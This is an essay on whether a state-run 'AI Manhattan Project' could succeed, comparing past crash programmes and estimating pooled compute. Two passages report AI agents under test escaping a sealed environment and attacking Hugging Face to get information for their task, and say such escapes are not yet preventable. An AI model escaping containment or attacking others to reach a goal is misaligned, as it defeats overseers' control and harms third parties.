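The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has collected records of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, from Olympic Games to nuclear power stations. About 91.5% ran over budget, over schedule or both, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget*. Only 0.5% met both targets and delivered the promised benefits, Flyvbjerg says in Thought Economics' *Bent Flyvbjerg*. The share finishing on budget and on time depends on the sample. It was 8.5% in Flyvbjerg's collection and 2.8% among the 3,022 projects in Saïd Business School's *How large are megaprojects and how can we improve their propensity to*. Cato Institute's *Megaprojects* lists changing ambitions, rare disasters that planners ignored, and misinformation about costs among the causes.

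These figures are a weak guide to research programmes, because much of the evidence comes from construction, where the builders already know that what they are building is possible. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021) describes one set of 2,062 public investments, all of them bridges, buildings, bus lines, dams, power plants, railways, roads or tunnels.

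A programme can also overrun its budget and still succeed. The Manhattan Project cost fifteen times its original estimate, and NASA's James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget but has worked very well since 2022. Other programmes keep to their timetable and budget without producing what their sponsors promised, which is roughly what happened with Japan's attempt to build a reasoning computer.

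### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to develop computers that would reason with knowledge instead of only calculating. Users would say what they wanted, and the computer would work out how to do it. MITI had recently helped Japanese firms improve their chipmaking, so American companies and officials took the plan seriously. The ministry created a central institute, ICOT, to run the project. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), it had a workforce of around 100 young engineers and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

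ICOT bet on logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and rules from which the computer draws conclusions, rather than a list of instructions. Given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. The designers expected that drawing such conclusions very fast, on many processors at once, would produce something like intelligence. ICOT built five models of its "parallel inference machine", one of them with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

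Japan's Fifth Generation project built machines that worked, but few people wanted them. Ordinary microprocessors sold in huge numbers, which paid for steady improvement, and specialised computers couldn't keep up. By 1992 the industry had moved in a direction MITI hadn't foreseen, and the ministry offered to give the project's software away. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a New York Times report from that June, which argued that Japan's persistence had become a liability.

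Faster inference also does little for a problem when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If a program has ten options at each step, looking *d* steps ahead means checking 10*ᵈ* sequences. A machine with 512 processors is at best 512 times as fast as a machine with one, and 512 is about 10²·⁷, so it can look fewer than three steps further ahead in the same time. To do much better, the program needs knowledge about which options to ignore, and in the 1980s people had to write most of that knowledge by hand.

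Whether Japan's Fifth Generation project failed depends on what it was for. Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged in 1992 that critics at home and abroad faulted it for missing "such grand goals". But Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) maintain in *Japan's technology policy* that its purpose was basic research for the world's benefit and never industrial competitiveness. In an official evaluation, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel judged it "an outstanding success" and praised its gains from parallel computing in particular (Bibel, 1992, *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*). Bibel had shared Fuchi's faith in logic since 1979, however, so he was not a sceptical judge. The project did advance parallel computing and train engineers, but it didn't produce the machines the government wanted, which would have been able to understand their users.

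### The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA started its own programme in 1983, partly in answer to Japan's, and spent almost exactly $1 billion on it over ten years. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to fund chips, computer designs and AI software together, expecting the advances to combine into machine intelligence. His director, Robert Cooper, knew Congress was unlikely to pay for anything so vague. The plan therefore promised three military products: a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

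The main AI bet was on expert systems. These programs combine a specialist's knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, with software that applies them to a case. Some were already useful. One that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment saved the company an estimated $40 million a year. But programmers had to build each system separately for one narrow job. DARPA wanted a general-purpose shell that anybody could fill with rules about a new subject.

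Such a shell would have to speed up the work enormously. In the 1970s, developers spent 20 person-years writing 475 rules for a medical system called MYCIN, or about 24 rules per person per year. DARPA's plan called for systems with 30,000 rules, which would have taken more than 1,200 person-years at that pace. In 1984 the agency hired two Californian start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build the shell. Each produced useful parts, but neither could make all the parts work together.

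Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the whole idea was mistaken. He argued that expert systems owed their success to clever programming for narrow tasks, and that AI had no general principles that carried over from one subject to another. He refused to renew either company's funding. Buyers had also turned away from the specialised computers that many AI researchers used, because general-purpose workstations had overtaken them, much as had happened in Japan.

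The three military products had very different fates, described in Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*:

- The navy's planning system worked. Developers tested it at Pearl Harbor on the same data that the fleet's headquarters received, and by 1987 it could do in 90 minutes some tasks that had taken 15 hours.
- The pilot's assistant passed a simulated test in 1988, though it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. It never reached a working cockpit, partly because it couldn't reliably recognise other aircraft's manoeuvres.
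- DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle. The plan needed computers hundreds or thousands of times faster than those available, and the army had seen no pressing need for the vehicle. When researchers forecast what machine vision could achieve, the official in charge found their figures too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent".

Management was poor too. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long. Kahn, Cooper and the executive they had hired to carry out the plan all left within months of one another in 1985. By the end of the decade DARPA had quietly moved its effort from machine intelligence to fast scientific computers, where its money had produced better results.

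But Roland and Shiman don't think better managers could have saved the original plan. Apollo's managers could coordinate millions of parts because the parts existed or were within reach. Strategic Computing's parts still had to be invented, so nobody could say in advance how they would fit together. The argument is persuasive, and Roland and Shiman had no obvious reason to flatter or punish the agency, which commissioned their history and then stopped paying for it.

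Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year, roughly 0.002% of US GDP and one two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share, so a supporter of crash programmes could argue that DARPA spent too little. More money would have bought more computers, but it isn't clear that it would have produced the missing ideas. When the AI budget tripled, one observer thought the programme risked having more money than scientists. DARPA got its self-driving vehicle only in its prize contests of the 2000s, when computers were far faster and researchers had better methods.

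### Failures outside AI

The Human Brain Project repeated some of these mistakes in Europe. In 2013, the project's first year, its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million, including €406 million from the European Union. In 2014 Markram and two fellow executives cut much of the research on cognition. Eighteen laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. In 2015 the project's board replaced the three executives with a larger group.

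When the project ended in 2023, its researchers had mapped about 200 brain regions in detail and built models that might help surgeons treat epilepsy, but they hadn't simulated a whole brain. The work was spread over 155 institutions in 19 countries, according to the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, and the results were fragmented. Neuroscientists also disagreed about how much detail a simulation would need and how to tell whether it had succeeded. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Cooper had faced the same pressure to make bold promises at DARPA. If politicians reward the boldest promises, they will tend to fund the programmes most likely to disappoint.

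President Nixon compared his campaign against cancer with the efforts to split the atom and reach the Moon. He asked for an extra $100 million in January 1971 and signed the National Cancer Act that December. The National Cancer Institute's annual budget grew from about $230 million in 1971 to more than $800 million in 1977, and the institute has since spent well over $100 billion. Some supporters had hoped for a cure by 1976, but the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

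Cancer is many diseases with different causes, and in 1971 biologists understood few of them. Much of the early money went into a search for viruses that cause human cancers, but viruses explained only a minority of cases. The campaign worked poorly as a crash programme, but it was a good long-term investment in biology because the virus research helped to reveal how damage to a cell's own genes can make it cancerous. Some modern drugs depend on that discovery.

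The Superconducting Super Collider, by contrast, lost political support as its cost rose. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated $4.4 billion. Physicists planned an 87-kilometre ring in Texas with nearly three times the design energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The science was sound, since the LHC later found the Higgs boson at about a fifth of the energy planned for Texas. But the estimate passed $11 billion, little of the expected foreign money arrived, and the end of the Cold War weakened the case for a prestige project. Congress had to approve funding every year, so each cost increase gave opponents another chance to stop the project. It cancelled the collider in October 1993, after spending about $2 billion and digging some 23 kilometres of tunnel.

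### Operation Warp Speed

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020) by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get Covid-19 vaccines much sooner, and regulators authorised two that December.

Its main method was to take financial risk away from companies. Suppose a vaccine has a 40% chance of approval and a production line costs $500 million. A firm that builds the line before the trial results come in needs a successful vaccine to earn at least $1.25 billion in operating profit to break even on average, so it will often prefer to wait. Waiting loses the firm some sales but does far more harm to the country, through deaths and lost output, so the government has good reason to pay for a line that may prove useless.

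The programme helped pay for trials and manufacturing of some vaccines, such as Moderna's. With Pfizer, it agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, to be paid only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer took no money from the programme for development, so it might well have had a vaccine by December anyway. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that companies made doses while trials were still running. The government also used its wartime procurement powers to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other orders, according to FDAnews' *GAO Vaccine Developers Face Challenges in Scaling Up Manufacturing*.

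GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that officials backed six vaccines and deliberately chose different technologies. Two used messenger RNA, two used a harmless virus to carry a gene and two used a purified protein. If one technology had failed, four candidates would have remained. Both messenger RNA vaccines succeeded first. A third vaccine followed in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, while the other two never won American authorisation.

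Warp Speed aimed for 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. One factory waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that normally arrived within a week. Even so, no earlier vaccine against a new disease had been developed so quickly. Warp Speed was not a full Manhattan-style programme, because the companies kept their own staff, factories and patents, and the cost was well under 0.1% of GDP. But it might be a better model for a state that wants a result soon and already has capable firms.

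### Conditions for success

Six conditions recur in explanations of these successes and failures. The table compares four successes (the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the LHC and Warp Speed) with the five failures. Some of the entries are debatable, and nine famous cases can't provide reliable odds.

| Condition | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists already know the basic principle | All four | Super Collider |
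| Outsiders can tell when the goal is reached | All four | Super Collider |
| The buyer cares little about price | All except the LHC | Arguably the war on cancer |
| Several routes run at once | Manhattan Project, Warp Speed | War on cancer, parts of Strategic Computing |
| Managers can change course | All four | Strategic Computing, Human Brain Project, war on cancer |
| Political support outlasts one government | Apollo, LHC | All except the Super Collider |

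The best-supported explanation is that failed programmes lacked a known scientific principle to build on. Hindsight may bias this judgement, because a principle looks better established after somebody has used it, and expert systems looked ready for wide use in 1983. A fairer test is whether anybody could calculate in advance roughly what success would take. British scientists in 1941 could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed, but nobody in 1983 could say how many rules would make a computer intelligent, and nobody in 2013 could say how detailed a simulated brain had to be.

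The outcomes of the nine cases could be explained equally well by whether the goal was clear or whether the science was ready, but Strategic Computing helps to separate the two. Its self-driving vehicle had clear targets for speed and distance and still failed, because the science of machine vision wasn't ready. Its speech recognition work also had numerical targets, including a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and researchers met them using statistical methods that already worked on a smaller scale. So a clear goal seems to help mainly when the science is ready. It also makes failure harder to hide, which protects taxpayers but may explain why some sponsors prefer vague goals.

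The evidence on price is weaker. The LHC succeeded even though its members watched spending closely, but it took a long time. A buyer willing to pay almost anything probably matters more for speed than for eventual success. Having a buyer who wants the product at all may matter more. The navy helped develop its planning system and then used it, whereas ICOT built machines that Japanese computer companies had little use for.

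Pursuing several technical routes at once helped with uranium separation and vaccines, where nobody could tell in advance which route would work, but Apollo didn't need to do this. The routes also have to differ in whatever might cause the programme to fail. DARPA hired two companies to build a general expert system, which protected it against one company's incompetence but not against the approach itself being wrong.

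Almost every programme changed course, so the freedom to do so doesn't by itself explain why some succeeded, but what managers changed does seem to matter. Groves and NASA changed their methods and kept the same goal. DARPA and the Human Brain Project eventually changed the goal itself, which was sensible once the original was unattainable but meant that the programmes had failed to achieve what they set out to do. ICOT probably changed too little, and kept building specialised machines as the market for them disappeared.

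The evidence that large programmes need lasting political support comes largely from the Super Collider, which lost it, compared with Apollo and the LHC, which kept it. Warp Speed produced its first vaccines before the presidency changed hands, and the Manhattan Project was within months of its first test when Truman succeeded Roosevelt. A programme that can finish within one government's term may not need the next government's support. Any programme that will take ten years does need it, but the other four failures kept their funding for a decade or more and still did not reach their goals.

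## Is building advanced AI enough like building the atomic bomb?

The case for an AI Manhattan Project rests on an analogy. If advanced AI resembles the atomic bomb in the ways that matter, a crash programme under state direction should suit it too. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI will soon become a decisive weapon.
2. A hostile rival may get it first.
3. Only a state can build it both quickly and safely.
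4. So the state should take over its development.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that superintelligence will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He thinks private laboratories can't protect such a system from Chinese spies, who could copy the finished model. He doubts that companies racing one another would slow down when safety tests looked worrying. He also objects to a chief executive commanding what would amount to a military force, pointing out that Americans keep nuclear weapons in check through elected government, courts and law, and don't let several companies hold arsenals of their own.

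The project Aschenbrenner has in mind could be largely private. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud-computing companies. He presents the government takeover mainly as a forecast. American officials neglected the bomb until late 1941 and then committed to it. In 2020 Congress went from near-indifference about Covid-19 to spending more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. He expects the government to respond to AI in the same way, whether or not anybody thinks it wise.

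Any two technologies differ, so a difference between AI and the bomb matters here only if it makes one of the steps above fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, concludes that nuclear history can inform AI policy despite the differences.

### How the forecast stands in December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as early as late 2026. He predicted that the leading companies would agree to merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, democracies would form a coalition, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Dubach compared the essay's predictions with events up to May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) and found no merger, no coalition and no trillions from Congress. Washington had even loosened its controls on chip exports.

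Later events point the same way. In November the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters. According to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, the attorney general said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". Later that month, in *AI #196*, the newsletter writer Zvi expected some joint guardrails for AI that would still fall far short of a takeover.

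Aschenbrenner thought that a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, would change the mood in Washington. Something close to that has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, in a sealed computer environment. According to Gibbons, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task. Two months later the US government settled for a voluntary accord with the companies.

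The attack may have been too mild to change policy. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian version of an essay from the American journal of that name, describes such incidents as remote from most people's lives and says they have caused no large-scale damage. A worse attack could still lead the government to step in, and the forecast has two years left. It is also loosely worded, so "some form of" government project might include the Genesis Mission, whose founding order compares it to the Manhattan Project. If the forecast requires a merger and a very large appropriation, it looks unlikely to come true in 2027 and doubtful for 2028.

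### Is AI a decisive weapon?

The bomb's military value was close to all-or-nothing. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even a crude one changes how other states treat it. AI improves gradually, so a country whose best model is six months behind still has a very capable model and should lose much less by coming second than it would have in a race for the bomb.

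Aschenbrenner answers that the steps could become enormous. If two countries are six months apart and progress is steady, the follower stays six months of progress behind. But if the leader's AI takes over AI research and makes it ten times faster, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at the old rate. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) raises the possibility that a large enough lead in AI might undermine deterrence, which depends on each side having weapons that would survive a first strike. So the claim that AI is a decisive weapon depends heavily on how much AI can speed up its own development.

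A technology that armies depend on may not need a state project. Every tank and missile factory uses electricity, but no government ran a Manhattan Project to develop it. Steel and computing also became essential to war while remaining mostly in private hands. Armies usually buy from an open industrial base and keep only the last few steps of production secret. If AI works like electricity, armies could buy models from companies and protect their own data and the tools they build around the models. That arrangement would fail if a finished model were itself a weapon that anyone with a copy could use.

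Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, also prefer the comparison with electricity in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. The grid started in the private sector, grew piecemeal and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Chessen and Martell call the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. They expect the country that applies AI most widely across its economy to gain the most, even if another country invents it. Both accounts fit today's AI better than the comparison with the bomb does, but they may not fit a system that can do almost any intellectual job with little help.

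### Is there a rival to beat?

Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but Germany was nowhere near having one when the war ended. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about Leo Szilard and the Cold War analyst Daniel Ellsberg, concludes that people should check whether a race is real before joining it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds evidence that the American story of a race misrepresents China's priorities, and notes that the story helps companies seeking government contracts and looser regulation. Some specialists likewise think Beijing is not pursuing AGI.

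But China doesn't need to race if it can steal what American laboratories develop. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders can't easily check this, but a company would plausibly struggle to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. The need for better security is probably the best argument for giving the government a larger role.

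It is a weaker argument for a full takeover, because AI spreads in ways that the bomb didn't. States could guard scarce uranium-235 and plutonium, but anyone who obtains a model's parameters, or weights, can copy them perfectly. Companies also publish some models' weights for anyone to download, and methods spread through research papers. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025, worked with a fraction of the leading laboratories' budgets, according to Dubach. Guards and background checks would make theft harder, though the army's guards at Los Alamos didn't stop Klaus Fuchs from passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Neither measure would recall what companies had already published.

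Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Few companies can make them, and a large training run needs so many that it is hard to hide. A government can restrict their sale without taking over any laboratories, as the United States already does.

### Would a state be faster or safer?

In 1942 no company had a commercial reason to build an atomic bomb, so the government had no industry to displace. With AI the companies came first, and *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out that the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector. A commentary in Mint adds that the government of the 1940s understood exactly what science it was dealing with. A state that took over AI today would depend on the companies' staff to tell it what to do next. An article in the South China Morning Post compares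 Washington to a tenant in the Genesis Mission, whereas it was the owner in the Manhattan Project.

The economic historian Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that the main difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is political economy. In a newspaper column, Tooze describes the leading figures in AI as businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, unlike the scientists, soldiers and officials of the nuclear age. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of disaster and ask for rules, people suspect them of trying to protect their market position. Tooze also thinks the comparison is falsely comforting, because people tell the nuclear story as one of danger successfully managed.

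He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Events in November 2026 support the point. According to Zvi, the market fell sharply after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and President Trump intervened to reinstate him. A government so sensitive to the share prices of AI companies would find it hard to take them over or slow them down.

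Private companies also profited from nuclear weapons, however. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and Tooze acknowledges that contractors received much of it and lobbied for more. The larger difference is that AI companies also have customers other than the government. Sales to these customers help pay for rapid development, so the state has less need to intervene to speed it up. But they also give companies a reason to release models early, which strengthens the case for the state to intervene on safety grounds.

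Gibbons shares Aschenbrenner's worry about unelected executives. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters elect the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The heads of AI companies answer to investors instead. But Gibbons notes that most Americans dislike giving one person sole control of nuclear weapons, so putting AI under the president would still leave power concentrated. She wants oversight and regulation of every developer, and possibly delays in releasing more capable models.

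She also contrasts the Pentagon, which uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, with AI companies, which make money by distributing their models as widely as they can. A state programme could keep its models locked away, which is an advantage, but it would still have to solve the problem that OpenAI met in July. Unlike a warhead, an AI agent may find a way out that its developers overlooked. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out, whether a company or a state owns the model.

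### Apollo as the alternative

Even if AI were a decisive weapon and a rival were close, the government could regulate the AI companies, buy from them or help them with security instead of taking them over. Aschenbrenner rejects regulation as too slow for a year in which the facts might change every week. His objection is serious if AI research suddenly accelerates, but weak if progress continues at roughly its present pace.

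Chessen and Martell accept the need for a large national programme but want to model it on Apollo. They think a secret military project would lose public trust, and cite American nuclear power, which by their count has caused only 11 deaths in 70 years but has remained associated with the bomb. They also fear it would provoke a contest to build data centres and power stations, and China is very good at building large infrastructure. Their open programme would help schools, small businesses and public services use AI. It would also pay for safety research, new energy supplies and technical approaches that companies neglect.

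These may all be good policies, but together they amount to industrial policy. A programme to spread AI throughout society would lack Apollo's single goal and deadline, so Apollo's success is weak evidence that it would work.

### How much of the science is known?

According to Martin and Halina, physicists had done most of the hard scientific work on the bomb before the Manhattan Project began. Writing in about 2019, they saw no similar groundwork in AI, because researchers didn't understand the principles behind intelligence. They also doubted that experts would agree on whether a system was AGI, whereas everybody at the Trinity test in 1945 knew the bomb had worked.

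Their point about the science has lost some of its force. Researchers have since found scaling laws, regular relationships between the compute in a training run and how accurately the resulting model predicts text. A simple version is

error = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is compute, *E* is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and researchers estimate *a* and *b* from smaller training runs. If *b* is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 11%. Halving it takes about a million times the compute. These gains are expensive, but a developer can estimate them before paying for a large run.

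Because of scaling, AI progress has become partly an industrial problem, and shortages of chips or electricity can hold developers back. By May 2026 buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of up to six years, according to Dubach. Aschenbrenner had foreseen that power would be a bottleneck, and his technical forecasts have done much better than his political ones. He also predicted that AI would soon master a difficult test of graduate-level science, and the best model's score rose from about 60% when he wrote to 94% by May 2026.

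But the formula predicts only how well a model guesses the next word. Nobody has an equation relating that accuracy to the ability to run a laboratory or manage a company. Nobody knows how many floating-point operations AGI needs, or whether today's methods would produce it at any scale. Experts can calculate in advance what success will take much better than they could for the Pentagon's effort of the 1980s, but much less well than they could for the bomb.

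AI that does research might narrow this gap. DARPA's money couldn't buy the ideas that Strategic Computing lacked, but if AI systems can produce ideas, a government with enough compute could get them that way. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but that they also might not. The main evidence is OpenAI's own measurements. A system that completes well-defined tasks still needs somebody to choose them, and in the failed programmes nobody knew which tasks would lead to success.

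### AI against the conditions for success

Six conditions recurred in the record of earlier programmes. Advanced AI clearly meets only one of them.

| Condition | Does advanced AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Scientists already know the basic principle | Partly: larger training runs bring predictable gains, but nobody knows how much is enough |
| Outsiders can tell when the programme has succeeded | Not for AGI, though they could for a narrower goal |
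| The buyer cares little about price | Only if a government believes it faces an emergency |
| Several routes run at once | Partly: companies compete, but mostly with similar methods |
| Managers can change course | Yes: new methods can usually run on the same chips |
| Political support outlasts one government | Unknown, and less important if the work takes under four years |

A state could improve some of these answers. It could replace "AGI" with a goal that outsiders can check, such as a system that completes month-long research projects without help and satisfies independent reviewers. It could also fund methods that companies ignore. But merging the laboratories could do harm, because it might leave one team with one approach. Groves avoided this by pursuing rival enrichment methods under a single command, and the director of an AI programme would need to do the same.

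The analogy holds fairly well for building a larger and better model, which takes money, chips, power and engineers. States have done comparable things before. The analogy holds poorly for delivering AGI by a fixed date, because nobody knows how far away AGI is. A government could promise a better model with some confidence, but if it promised AGI by a certain date, the promise would be more like DARPA's plans of 1983 than Groves's forecast of 1944.

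Whether a government should try is a separate question from whether it could succeed. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technology has prompted similar calls for political control. The Manhattan Project gives some support to both sides. It put the bomb under public authority but left the scientists who built it with little say over its use. Martin and Halina recount that in 1945 a group of these scientists in Chicago warned of an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb in war, but the government used it anyway.

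## How much faster could a state build AI by pooling money, chips and power?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly two years sooner than companies would on the existing trend. They reached this estimate in two ways, one starting from a budget and the other from chip sales.

### Starting from a budget

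Suppose the government spends the same share of GDP as NASA did at its peak, about $244 billion a year, for three years. It then uses every chip it has bought in a single run lasting 100 days. The compute is the product of these factors:

| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $244 billion | NASA's peak share of GDP |
| Share that buys hardware | 0.8 | Other costs take the rest |
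| Three years of purchases | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | A dollar buys 30% more computing each year |
| Speed per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second | Equivalent to paying about $45,000 for an H100 |
| Shorter numbers | 2 | Chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | Chips in training runs reach about 40% of their top speed |
| Length of run | 8.64 million seconds | 100 days |

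The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 300 times what Grok 3 used. At the Manhattan Project's share, spending halves to $122 billion a year and the result halves to 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The lower figure is probably a better estimate for a single programme, since Apollo without the rest of NASA also peaked at the Manhattan Project's share.

The chips in this calculation come to about 17 million H100-equivalents at NASA's share and 8.6 million at the Manhattan share. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, whatever chips supply it. The unit is based on manufacturers' specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ.

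Berg and Ho's prices have held up well. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent, including the buildings. At that price, three years of spending at NASA's share would buy the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, not far below the 17 million at Berg and Ho's prices.

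The dates have held up less well, because the three years of purchases were meant to begin in 2025 and no such programme began that year. A programme running from 2027 to the end of 2029 would have better chips, and the same share of GDP would buy about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But an earlier Epoch report considered whether companies could reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade by keeping up their usual fourfold yearly growth. Starting in 2027 with this budget would therefore gain little or nothing over that trend.

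### Starting from chip sales

Berg and Ho's other estimate is based on how many chips the country will have, rather than on government budgets. They used the sales of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to value the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion, allowing for wear over four years. They then projected purchases averaging $230 billion a year. The existing and projected hardware together came to 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

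They estimate that a 100-day run on those chips would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic in the table above, 27 million chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is still close to their headline figure.

American companies were expected to spend the $230 billion a year even without a national project. In this scenario, the government adds no money. It gets its larger model entirely by pooling chips that would have served many companies and using them for one training run.

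The power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City uses on average. They reasonably allowed for chips becoming more efficient, but they also multiplied by the utilisation of 0.4. A chip that achieves 40% of its top speed uses more than 40% of its full power, since it spends much of the remaining time moving data, and the site has to supply the peaks. Without that factor, the requirement is 18.5 GW. New Carlisle draws about 1.1 GW, and at its ratio of power to computing, 27 million H100-equivalents would need over 40 GW.

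Berg and Ho concluded that power would not hold a project back, pointing to 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants planned for 2027. Those plants would cover a demand of 7.4 GW, but not 18.5 GW. Pooling existing chips makes the problem easier because they already have a power supply. A state that links them across many sites could avoid building most of the new plants, but it would have to coordinate a single training run over long distances.

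### Two sources of gain

New money and consolidation both give the project more compute, and the same formula converts either gain into time. If a project multiplies the leading developer's compute by *k*, and that compute would otherwise have grown by a factor of *g* each year, then

years gained = ln *k* / ln *g*

The formula gives the number of years of ordinary growth that would produce the same increase. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5. If compute grows fourfold a year, that equals a lead of 1.0 to 1.2 years. The rest of the two-year lead they estimated has to come from spending more or building faster.

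### Private spending has overtaken both programmes

By 2026 companies were spending a larger share of US GDP on AI than the government once spent on the atomic bomb. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, according to Tom's Hardware. Taking US GDP as $32 trillion, that is about 2.3%, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share and almost three times NASA's. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had raised its own plan to about $220 billion.

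This comparison somewhat overstates the companies' spending on AI in the United States. Their capital spending includes warehouses and ordinary computers, and Epoch AI assumes that only about 70% of the largest cloud companies' investment is there. If we assume that three-quarters of the $725 billion is for AI, the American part comes to about 1.2% of GDP. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counted only AI-related buildings, computers and networking in the United States and found that investment was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter, equal to NASA's share at its peak.

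State spending of another 0.8% of GDP would add about $256 billion, or 35%, to the four companies' planned spending. The computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, so a 35% increase equals about four months of growth. A budget at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would add about two months. These are upper limits because they assume that factories could fill the extra orders.

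At present it seems a state couldn't build AI any faster by pooling money, chips and power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even with record spending the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In this market, a new buyer with $256 billion would mostly raise prices and take chips from other buyers.

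Outbidding other buyers for chips could still help the programme. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a single laboratory with $256 billion a year would have about five times as much to spend. By the formula above, that would gain it a little over a year. But the state could get much the same result for far less money by pooling the companies' chips.

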